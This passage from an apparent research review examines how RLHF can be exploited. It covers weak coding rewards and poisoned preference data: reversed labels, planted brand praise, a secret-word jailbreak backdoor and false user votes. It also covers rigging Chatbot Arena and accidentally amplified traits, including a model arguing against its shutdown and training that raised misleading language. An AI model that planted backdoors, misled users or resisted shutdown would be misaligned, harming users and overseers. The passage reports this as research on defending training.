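The programming result holds up best. The policy saw the full problem in about two thirds of cases, and the reward did check correctness, though weakly. The control with all the tests suggests that the weak reward caused the effect. But the reward came from automatic tests chosen to resemble human checking. The result supports the claim that a model trained to pass a hurried inspection will pass such inspections more often, but it can't show how a model would behave if its reward model were trained on programmers' actual judgements.

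### Later studies

No one appears to have published a repeat of the human evaluation on a repaired pipeline. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), the closest later test of the programming setup, used no human evaluators. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks. One condition rewarded the model for passing each task's original tests, about three per task, and the other rewarded it for passing about a hundred generated tests. Zhang registered the main comparisons in advance and ran each condition five times.

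The weak tests rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. In many of the other cases, the larger set of tests may have been at fault. But the share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow during training. It was already at its long-run level in the first steps. Untrained models made the same mistakes. On new tasks, the two conditions finished only 0.2 percentage points apart. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

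This is evidence against the idea that a model will learn to exploit any gap in the tests. It doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' programming result, because Zhang measured how many wrong programs passed the tests, while Wen and colleagues measured how many wrong programs people failed to catch. Zhang's tasks were also much easier, and Zhang used the tests that came with the benchmark, whereas Wen and colleagues chose the two easiest. The training was short, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

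*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a result closer to the original claim. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48%. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more of four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). Ratings and misleading language rose together, which is consistent with training teaching the model to mislead. But measuring misleading language in the text doesn't establish how many people came away with a false belief.

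A human study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), bears on how the reading answers may have worked. Its participants judged AI answers with or without the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Both additions led people to accept more answers as correct. The researchers measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{answers accepted but wrong}}{\text{answers accepted}}$$

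False trust differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of all wrong answers that people accept. If a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers and people accept 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, false trust is 33% and the false positive rate is 40%. False trust was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it gave points on both sides. Wen and colleagues' reading task always required a one-sided argument, so some of the false positives probably came from that format even before training. The 2026 study did not compare models before and after training, so it can't explain the rise in false positives.

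## Raters who give false feedback on purpose

The raters in the experiments described so far judged answers honestly, though sometimes badly. A dishonest rater can do more damage by choosing which mistake the model learns. Casper and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how feasible such an attack would be. Several groups have since tried it on models they trained themselves.

The studies gave attackers very different kinds of access. In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker could reverse existing labels. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could add whole comparisons, including the answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated an annotator who writes prompts and labels the answers. Ordinary users can only send messages and vote on the replies, and in 2025 researchers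 at MIT tested whether that is enough for an attack. The table lists the studies in the same order.

| What the attacker can do | Share of data altered | Model trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse labels after reading the whole dataset | 5% | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Longer answers than a clean model's to 73% of prompts |
| Add comparisons and write the answers | 1% or 4.6% | FLAN-T5, 11 billion | Frequent praise or criticism of a chosen name in 18 of 24 cases |
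| Write prompts and label the answers | 5% | Llama 2, 7 and 13 billion | A secret word unlocks harmful answers |
| Send messages and vote on replies | Mostly 10% to 40% | Zephyr, 7 billion | Acceptance of invented facts in multiple-choice tests, and insecure code |

### Reversed labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues studied an attacker who could reverse labels but not write any text. The attacker could read all of the about 330,000 comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, before choosing which labels to reverse. Each label recorded which of two answers was less harmful. The attacker wanted the model to write longer answers, which cost more because companies usually charge for language models by the token.

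The RankPoison method selects label reversals that favour long answers while doing little damage to safety. For comparison, the researchers also reversed labels at random among pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter answer.

| Training data | Average answer | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 tokens | – | 7.4% |
| 5% reversed at random | 74 tokens | 57% | 13.7% |
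| 5% reversed by RankPoison | 86 tokens | 73% | 9.9% |

An extra 23 tokens would be hard to notice but would do little harm. The reward model also changed less than the answers might suggest. It scored the longer of two test answers higher 42% of the time after clean training and 50% of the time after the attack, so the attack removed a preference for short answers without creating one for long answers. The attack had a more striking effect when the researchers changed its goal to an excited tone, raising the frequency of exclamation marks in answers from 1.7% to 76.3%.

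They also tried to limit the effect to questions beginning with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of those questions and 54% of the others, so the attack was not very selective.

Five percent of this dataset is about 16,500 labels. A single annotator would be unlikely to control that many, or to see everyone else's. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is a worst case because it assumes full access to the data. An attacker might not need so many labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a way to replace a set of reversed labels with a smaller set that produces the same reward model, though this too would presumably require detailed knowledge of the dataset.

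A simple defence didn't work well. Wang, Wu and colleagues discarded the 5% of comparisons that the reward model fitted worst. The poisoned model still gave longer answers than the clean one to 65% of prompts, and the share of harmful answers rose to 12%.

### Planted answers

Comparisons are expensive to collect, so many developers download public datasets. Baumgärtner and colleagues considered an attacker who adds comparisons to one of these datasets so that the trained model will mention a particular name, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or Planned Parenthood, favourably or unfavourably. They tested six names with both attitudes on two datasets, for 24 cases in total. They added 3,500 comparisons to 349,000 from Reddit, or 1%, and 2,000 to 44,000 from Anthropic's published data on helpfulness, or 4.6%. They used Google's PaLM 2 to write the planted answers to resemble the originals.

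The policy was first trained to imitate the preferred answers, including planted ones. It then had three rounds of best-of-N with 32 answers to each prompt, training on the selected answers each time. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted became more common over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the selected answers by the end.

Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, at least 95% of the selected answers praised the chosen name. In five of the unfavourable cases, the share that criticised it never rose above about 3%. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the attack.

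A tester would notice the attack after reading a few answers, because the chatbot praises Coca-Cola in nearly every reply. Baumgärtner and colleagues concede that the attack can be "over-aggressive". An advertiser would prefer occasional mentions in relevant conversations, but the researchers left that to future work. The planted answers may also have scored well partly because of how PaLM 2 wrote them. Even a reward model trained on the clean Reddit data scored them above the original preferred answers about 65% of the time, compared with 90% after poisoning.

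This attack altered the examples that the policy imitated as well as the comparisons that trained the reward model. The researchers estimate that poisoning only the reward model would work if the clean policy already gave the wanted kind of mention in more than about 5.3% of its answers. The arithmetic of best-of-N explains why there must be some such threshold. If a share $s$ of the policy's answers contain the mention, the chance that at least one of 32 does is

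$$1 - (1-s)^{32}$$

The poisoned reward model can only select from answers that the policy writes, so its effect depends on $s$. With $s$ at 5.3%, about 82% of prompts would have an answer containing a mention to reward, compared with only 3% with $s$ at 0.1%.

### Why the policy is harder to corrupt than the reward model

The same limit helps explain Rando and Tramèr's results. They simulated an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. The annotator wants to create a backdoor, so that the model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies for anyone who includes the secret word.

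They used about 42,500 of Anthropic's published comparisons on harmlessness. The table shows how often the seven-billion-parameter reward model scored the harmless answer higher.

| Share poisoned | Comparisons | Accuracy without the secret word | Accuracy with it | Backdoor in the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | No |
| 5% | About 2,100 | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
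| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

Falsifying 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt the reward model, but changing the policy required about 5%. Results were similar for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Part of the reason is that the reward model was only weakly corrupted at 0.5% poisoning. It preferred the harmful answer in 57.5% of pairs containing the secret word, which gives the policy an inconsistent incentive. At 5% poisoning, its accuracy had fallen almost to 27%, which is what a reward model that was right 73% of the time would score if it reversed every judgement.

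The attacker also loses control once PPO begins, because they can label answers for the reward model's training but not the answers that the policy writes during PPO. The researchers reused the attacker's and other annotators' prompts for PPO, so with 0.5% poisoning only one prompt in 200 contained the secret word. The policy would usually have given a harmless answer even to that prompt, so the corrupted reward model had very few harmful answers to reinforce. With 5% poisoning, ten times as many prompts contained the word. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF resists small attacks because it already has to tolerate disagreement among honest annotators.

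This gap is evidence of some robustness, and it means a study that tests only the reward model can exaggerate the danger to users. But 5% isn't a fixed threshold. A second pass of PPO made the attack work with 3% of the data, though less well than with 5%. An attack limited to requests about murder also succeeded at 3% but had little effect on other topics. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) makes the more general point that preference labels affect the trained policy indirectly, so the result of an attack is hard to predict.

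When a backdoor did form, RLHF made the secret word unlock harmful answers even on topics that had not appeared in the poisoned data. Training a model only to imitate the poisoned examples did not have this effect.

Some of the experiment's assumptions favoured the attacker. Nobody checked the labels, and both stages of training used the same prompts. If a developer used new prompts for PPO, the policy would probably never see the secret word and so could not learn what it unlocked. But the attacker could not tailor prompts to the model under attack, because the researchers used answers that Anthropic's models had written years earlier.

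The trained models were also poor chatbots. When asked whether to run over a person who was blocking a car, the model trained on clean data replied, "Sorry, what?" In the paper's sample answers, the models with 10% poisoning replied with only three dots when a harmful request lacked the secret word. A developer would surely investigate such replies, even though the automatic measure of harm did not flag them.

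### A user who can only vote

A user of a commercial chatbot has much less power than an annotator, because the user can't edit the dataset or write the answers in it. The MIT researchers showed that this limits users less than it seems to. Users decide what to ask, so they can often get a chatbot to say something false and then give the reply a thumbs-up. If the company trains on that vote, the model may become more likely to repeat the false statement to other people.

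The researchers tested this with KTO on Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot. They tried to teach it invented things, such as an African jungle animal called a Wag, and false financial news, such as a report that Apple had cancelled production of the iPhone 17. They also tried to make it write insecure code.

In multiple-choice tests, the model's acceptance of an invented fact rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%. Success depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. A few hundred had a measurable effect, even when the researchers mixed them with a much larger amount of honest feedback.

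The rise from 5% is large, but the final figures may be close to chance. The researchers' published examples each offer two statements, only one of which comes from the false claims. If all the questions had this form, guessing would score 50%, so the model would have gone from reliably rejecting the invented fact to being undecided or slightly in favour of it.

A later version of the paper added a more realistic test. The model answered open questions such as "What is Wag?", and the researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether the false claims had influenced its replies. For invented facts, the answers mostly did not change. A user who asked about the animal would usually not have received the attacker's description, even though the model had become more likely to pick it from a list. The researchers also lowered the learning rate for this test to keep the model from collapsing during KTO training.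 The settings behind the multiple-choice results may therefore have produced a chatbot that nobody would release.

The effect was also much smaller with DPO than with KTO on the same data and model, so the danger depends on how a company trains on its users' votes.

Insecure code was the exception. After training on poisoned feedback, the model wrote code that skipped a security check when connecting to a website, even in ordinary open-ended answers. This may be because the change was so small. The model could already write the program and only had to alter one setting, whereas describing a Wag required it to produce, unprompted, a whole set of facts it had no other basis for. The result is worrying because many users would run such code without noticing the flaw, but it comes from a single type of flaw in one seven-billion-parameter model.

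### Whether the number or the share matters

Rando and Tramèr reached nearly the opposite conclusion to that of the MIT researchers. They found that two passes over data with 3% poisoning had less effect than one pass over data with 5%, even though the two passes exposed the policy to more poisoned prompts in total. They took this as a sign that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than their number.

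The two results may not conflict. Rando and Tramèr's dataset had a fixed size, so a higher share always meant more distinct poisoned examples, and a second pass over the data only repeated them. Their result could mean that a model learns more from new examples than from repeated ones. The MIT researchers separated number from share by varying the amount of honest feedback.

Honest feedback is also likely to offer limited protection, because votes on recipes and homework don't contradict a false claim about a Wag. Likewise, in the experiments with simulated users, the chatbot learned to mislead 2% of users despite ratings from the other 98%, who wanted good advice. A lie about a well-known company might be harder to plant, because other users would ask about the company and vote for accurate answers.

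For a large product, it matters a lot whether an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training examples or a fixed number. Meta trained its model of "Love" reactions on a million examples. An attacker who needed 5% of them would have to supply 50,000, while one who needed a fixed number might need only a few hundred. Nobody has published a test at that scale.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

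False votes can also distort a public ranking without changing any model. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until people have voted, to keep them from favouring one company. Researchers at Google and four universities tested this protection in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) and found that simple classifiers could recognise a chosen model's answers by their words with about 95% accuracy.

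They then simulated an attacker who votes only after recognising the target model, and added the false votes to about 1.7 million real ones from the site's records. Every match the attacker requests counts as an interaction, even if the attacker doesn't vote.

| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
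| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The number of votes is surprisingly low, but the number of interactions is a better measure of the effort. The site has 129 models and draws opponents at random, so a given model appears in only about one match in 65.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack. The site calculates all the models' scores together, so a vote against a close rival can help the target model even in a match without it. In a simulation where the attacker always knew which models were competing, 20,000 rigged matches raised a model by about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in the target's own matches.

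They report that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's ranking. This figure counts every match, so it should be compared with the interactions in the table, not the votes. But many of their tests used a model ranked about 92nd, where neighbouring models' scores are probably closer together than at the top. In a smaller but more realistic simulation with 25 models, the attacker had to guess which models were competing. Models rose by an average of five places when the attacker had the site's voting records and three when the attacker had only the published scores.

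The simulations left out most of the site's defences. Its operators already used bot detection, limited how often people could vote, checked for suspicious users and discarded votes on answers that revealed a model's name. They began adding logins and CAPTCHA tests after the Google-led team reported the weakness in August 2024.

These measures work mainly by making attacks more expensive. The researchers estimated that an attack on an undefended site would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifiers. If the site counted only votes on prompts nobody had used before, each interaction would cost about $2.20. Moving a model from second place to first would then cost about $99,000, which a large company could easily afford but a hobbyist could not.

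Identifying the false votes themselves is harder. The operators can look for users whose preferences differ from everyone else's, but an attacker can copy the public ranking in matches that don't matter to the attack. The Google-led team suggested showing users a slightly inaccurate ranking to expose anyone who copied it, though this would also mislead honest visitors. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for unlikely winners, but their attack still moved its target up six or seven places under the strictest version of this rule.

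As of January 2025, the operators knew of no attempt to rig the rankings. Meta reached a high rank with an experimental version of Llama 4 a few months later, but those voters were apparently expressing real preferences. Rigged votes could also affect training, since developers can use Arena votes as comparison data, as Wen and colleagues did in their reading experiment.

### Commercial systems

Companies that train on user feedback disclose little about how they filter and combine it. A company could ignore feedback from new accounts, limit how much any one person's votes count, or remove conversations in which the user seems to have dictated the answer. The MIT researchers told major providers about their attack and acknowledge that unpublished filters may already block it.

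Public information suggests that an attacker would face more obstacles in practice than in the experiments. OpenAI and Meta both combined users' reactions with other rewards, which false votes would have to outweigh. Meta also used the reactions to train a reward model, so an attacker would have to corrupt that model enough to change the policy. Rando and Tramèr's smaller attacks failed at this step. A company that applied KTO directly to its users' votes would lack that protection.

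When a program checks a model's answers during training, dishonest raters have no preference labels to falsify. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) credits this robustness to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used with such checks. But the protection comes from the automatic reward, because a developer can also run GRPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons. This protection also requires the developer to control the computers used for training. The paper cites an attack on a decentralised version of GRPO, in which untrusted participants supplied the answers used for training.

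No one appears to have publicly documented a real attack of this kind on a commercial chatbot's training. This is mildly reassuring, since many people would enjoy manipulating ChatGPT, but a backdoor is designed to stay hidden until someone uses it, and a company that found one would have little reason to announce it. Companies could measure the risk by having staff use ordinary accounts to vote for harmless invented facts, then checking whether the next model repeats them, but none seems to have published such a test.

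## Unwanted traits that raters reward by accident

RLHF can reinforce an unwanted trait even when no attacker chose it and every rater is honest, competent and indifferent to it. Comparisons don't record why a rater chose an answer, so if a model's better answers also tend to praise a certain brand, raters who pick the better answers will also mark praise for that brand as preferred in the training data.

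### How a reward model credits an irrelevant word

Suppose a reward model scores answers on only two features:

$$r = a\,q + b\,w$$

Here $q$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and $w$ is 1 if the answer contains the word "indeed" and 0 if it doesn't. Raters ignore the word and choose the good answer 90% of the time. But in every pair they see, the good answer contains "indeed" and the bad one doesn't. The two scores therefore always differ by $a+b$, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when $\sigma(a+b) = 0.9$, which gives $a+b \approx 2.2$. Every split of the 2.2 between $a$, the weight on quality, and $b$, the weight on the word, fits the comparisons equally well.

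| What the reward model credits | $a$ | $b$ | Predicted choice of the good answer in the data | Predicted choice of "indeed" between equally good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Both equally | 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 75% |
| The word only | 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 90% |

All three reward models fit the data equally well and would do equally well on new comparisons of the same kind. If both weights started at zero, training would produce the even split, because the two weights would always receive the same updates. A real reward model might put more weight on the word than the even split does, since a word is easier to detect than quality. If two equally good answers started out equally likely and only one contained "indeed", a policy trained against the even split with a KL weight of $\beta = 0.1$ would be about 59,000 times as likely to give that one as the other.

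More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. The data would need pairs of equally good answers in which only one contains the word. Raters would choose each answer about half the time, so the best value of $b$ would be zero.

Training can spread a word even if the reward model gives no credit for it, as long as the policy's good answers contain it more often than its bad ones. The analysis of sycophancy by Shapira and colleagues applies to any trait, so training makes a word more common whenever answers containing it have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than the rest, whatever the reason. Suppose half the answers are good and score 1, the rest score 0, and "indeed" appears in 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, training almost eliminates the bad answers, so the word's frequency rises from 50% to 80%. It stops there because the reward model scores all good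 answers equally. If the reward model also gave credit for the word, training would push its frequency towards 100%.

Researchers first studied this problem systematically in robotics. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on about 52,000 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. The labels came from a formula for the true reward, so no human bias was involved. The reward models predicted 93% to 98% of new comparisons correctly, but the robots trained on them did badly. One robot had to feed a person with a spoon. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so moving it further back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon back, and the robot tried to move it behind the person's head. This robot succeeded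 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. On an itch-scratching task, the rates were 1% and 97%.

### A language model with the link built in

Hahm and colleagues tested how RLHF affects a language model whose good answers share an irrelevant trait. They altered a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI", regardless of the subject, while its other answers tended to be unhelpful or harmful. The pattern was strongest when the prompt contained the phrase "can you".

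GPT-4.1 ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Twenty people then did the same task for about 1,000 prompts.

| Which answer mentioned "AI" | GPT-4.1 as rater | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 41% | 36% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Both | 3% | 4% |
| Neither | 56% | 58% |

Given two nearly identical answers, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with the word higher in 77% of such pairs.

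Optimisation then raised the word's frequency from 19% to 100% under both PPO and DPO, and from 20% to 60% under best-of-16. The PPO runs used a KL weight of only 0.001, so even a slight preference for the word could have had a large effect, but DPO reached 100% with a more usual weight of 0.1. GPT-4.1 also judged that the answers were improving, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought the training was going well.

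The researchers varied the link between the word and quality in further best-of-N experiments.

| Version of the model | Frequency with one answer | Frequency with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 60% |
| Link present for all prompts | 45% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B instead of Qwen | 24% | 78% |
| Answers with the word only slightly better | 11% | 33% |
| Answers with and without the word about equally good | – | No increase |

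The last row is the most important control, because breaking the word's link with quality stopped the amplification. The row above it shows that even a small advantage in quality was enough to triple the word's frequency. This matters because the original gap in quality was far larger than the gap between two typical chatbot answers.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other traits. Three were promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, and three were propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism. The last three were "instrumental goals", which would help an AI system achieve almost any other goal: self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning. All nine traits became more common as N grew. In 32% to 43% of pairs, only the preferred answer showed the trait, while in less than 2% only the rejected answer did.

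The behaviour was milder than the names of the instrumental goals suggest. In the self-preservation variant, the model wrote about its own usefulness and the drawbacks of switching it off, but took no action to prevent a shutdown. "Acquiring resources" mostly meant asking the user for more information, which is often good for a chatbot to do. The researchers also tested these nine traits only by selecting among answers, without training a policy.

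Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried four that other groups had trained, including the Skywork Llama model from the audits of reward models. In nearly identical pairs of answers, these models scored the one without "AI" higher about 70% to 87% of the time. But best-of-N still selected answers containing the word more often as N grew, because this policy's good answers tended to contain it.

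The researchers isolated the effect of the comparisons by using them to train a reward model for two ordinary models without the link. When answer quality peaked under PPO, the word's frequency had risen from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. These smaller rises suggest that much of the original effect came from the policy's own answers. In a separate test, the researchers mixed comparisons that favoured the word into Anthropic's published data. Best-of-N amplified the word when these comparisons made up 5% of the total.

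The experiment did not require the model to intend to interfere with its training, or even to recognize that it was being trained, although the paper's name for the effect, "alignment tampering", suggests deliberate interference. The researchers created the link between trait and quality themselves, so the results show what RLHF would do with such a link. Whether ordinary models have one is an open question, according to the paper.

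### Detection and the cost of remedies

The altered model tended to write two kinds of answer to the same prompt, and the reward model scored one kind higher. Hahm and colleagues used this pattern to look for the problem without knowing the trait. They sampled 512 answers to each prompt, recorded a language model's internal activations for each answer, and tested whether high-scoring and low-scoring answers formed separate clusters.

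The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered model and only two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which hinted at what triggered the behaviour. The method was a weak detector, since it found 56% of the prompts containing the phrase, and only 44% of the prompts it flagged contained it. The paper calls the other 56% of flagged prompts its false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of harmless prompts that a test flags, which was about 17% here. The method would probably also miss a trait that varies gradually, such as length, because the answers would not form two clusters.

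Collecting fresh comparisons reduced the amplification, but only after several rounds. In each round, the researchers added comparisons of the best policy's answers, trained a new reward model and restarted from the original policy. The word "AI" still spread quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then both answers contained "AI" in 65% of pairs, so the reward model couldn't learn from those pairs to prefer the word. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

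Three methods for making reward models more robust had a similar drawback under PPO. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds comparisons between answers to different prompts to balance out irrelevant features. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer the reward model retains.

| Method | Highest frequency of "AI" | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
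| WARM | 100% | Over 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so the two methods that limited the word's use also lost much of the gain in quality. With best-of-N, none of the three methods prevented the amplification.

The experiment's design may largely explain this trade-off. The altered model wrote few good answers without "AI", so a method that suppressed the word would also suppress most of its good answers. An ordinary model that sometimes praises a brand presumably writes many good answers without doing so, and training could favour those.

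### Links that nobody built in

Length is the best-documented natural example. In some datasets, longer answers won most comparisons, and reward models trained on those datasets learned to favour length. For other traits, it is hard to tell whether raters like the trait itself or something that accompanies it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for features that predict raters' choices, without deciding in advance what to look for, and found many. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, after adjusting for length. Those raters may have disliked environmental advice, or the answers that offered it may have tended to miss the point of the question. Movva and colleagues note that their method can't establish what caused the choices, but that a model can learn a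 feature whether or not it caused them.

Language models may overuse certain words for a similar reason. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared a base Llama model with the version that Meta had trained further, including on preferences. When continuing scientific abstracts, the later version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. The researchers then had people choose between pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with more of the words that had become common. After the researchers excluded careless participants, people chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This preference is tiny, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it would be enough to turn an even split into about 72%.

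Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat words like "nuanced" as a sign of quality. However, people chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most. If Meta's raters felt the same way, the word must have spread for some other reason, possibly because it appeared in answers they liked. The later training also included example answers, so raters' preferences may not have caused the increase.

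Some links between wanted and unwanted traits may come from the subject matter itself. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets and three model sizes. They removed the little political content they found, then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations. In a simple check, differences in wording explained the result for only one dataset. The lean was strongest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, which casts doubt on the explanation that the left-leaning statements were more often true. The cause remains unknown, and Fulay and colleagues did not train a policy to see whether it would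 pick up the lean.

The clearest case in a commercial product is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT mentioned them 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, and traces the habit to a reward for the optional, playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, that reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were nearly 80 times as common in them as in other replies.

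The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's answers as training examples reinforced the habit. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also tended to mention goblins, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress these mentions.

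This shows that an incidental trait can spread in ordinary training without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because OpenAI doesn't say whether people's judgements shaped the Nerdy reward. Mentioning goblins is also arguably part of a playful style, so the reward may have favored it directly.

Once developers identify a trait, they can sometimes correct the data with little effort. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters strongly disliked refusals and often favoured toxic answers instead. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 37% without reducing overall performance. These voters probably did dislike the refusals themselves, but relabelling should also work for a trait that merely accompanies good answers.

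A trait is harder to correct when nobody thought to look for it. The interpretability company Goodfire studied Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 comparisons behind the Allen Institute for AI's (Ai2's) Olmo models. Training on Dolci improved general performance but made models more willing to comply with some harmful requests, a problem that developers routinely test for. The training also had an effect that developers don't test for. According to Ai2, Olmo became more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish.

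## Attempts to make human feedback harder to exploit

Developers can't list every flaw in their raters and reward models in advance, so most remedies try to make training less sensitive to flaws in general. RLHF already works fairly well despite random mistakes in the labels.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose raters choose the better of two answers with probability $p$, and a researcher then reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels at random. The better answer now wins with probability $\tilde p$, where

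$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p), \qquad \tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as the share of reversed labels, $\varepsilon$, is below one half, the better answer still wins more often than it loses. If it would win $p = 80\%$ of comparisons without reversals, it wins 62% when 30% of labels are reversed. The difference between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but training with a KL weight of $\beta = 0.1$ would still take a model that gives each answer half the time to one that gives the better answer more than 99% of the time. Detecting the preference does require roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, or about 6 times as many with 30% reversed, 25 times with 40% and 100 times with 45%.

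Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out like this. Suppose only 10% of labels are wrong, but they all fall in the one-eighth of pairs where the worse answer flatters the user. Four in five labels in those pairs are then wrong, so the reward model learns to prefer flattery, and more comparisons of the same kind strengthen that preference.

Experiments with random errors fit this arithmetic. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models on each from four base models. The 16 reward models kept 79% to 95% of their accuracy, and 13 kept at least 90%. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the models held up, because guessing is right half the time. A reward model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of it is right only about 55% of the time. As the formula predicts, the errors mostly lowered the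 reward models' confidence rather than reversing their predictions.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong preference labels affect a policy. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO, using a larger reward model in place of raters. Below 30% noise, each 10-point increase in wrong labels lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, training improved the model slightly. A stronger KL penalty didn't reduce the damage, but discarding the least certain comparisons sometimes did.

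In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random labelling errors with systematic ones. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's published comparisons, reversing labels either at random or in a way that favoured shorter answers. They tested DPO, a DPO variant designed to tolerate wrong labels (Dr.DPO), and their own method, GAPO. GAPO briefly shifts the model's weights to weaken its preferences, then gives less influence to the comparisons whose preference weakens most. The table shows how often each trained model ranked new pairs correctly.

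| Method and type of error | None reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO, by length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO, random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr.DPO, by length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| GAPO, random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

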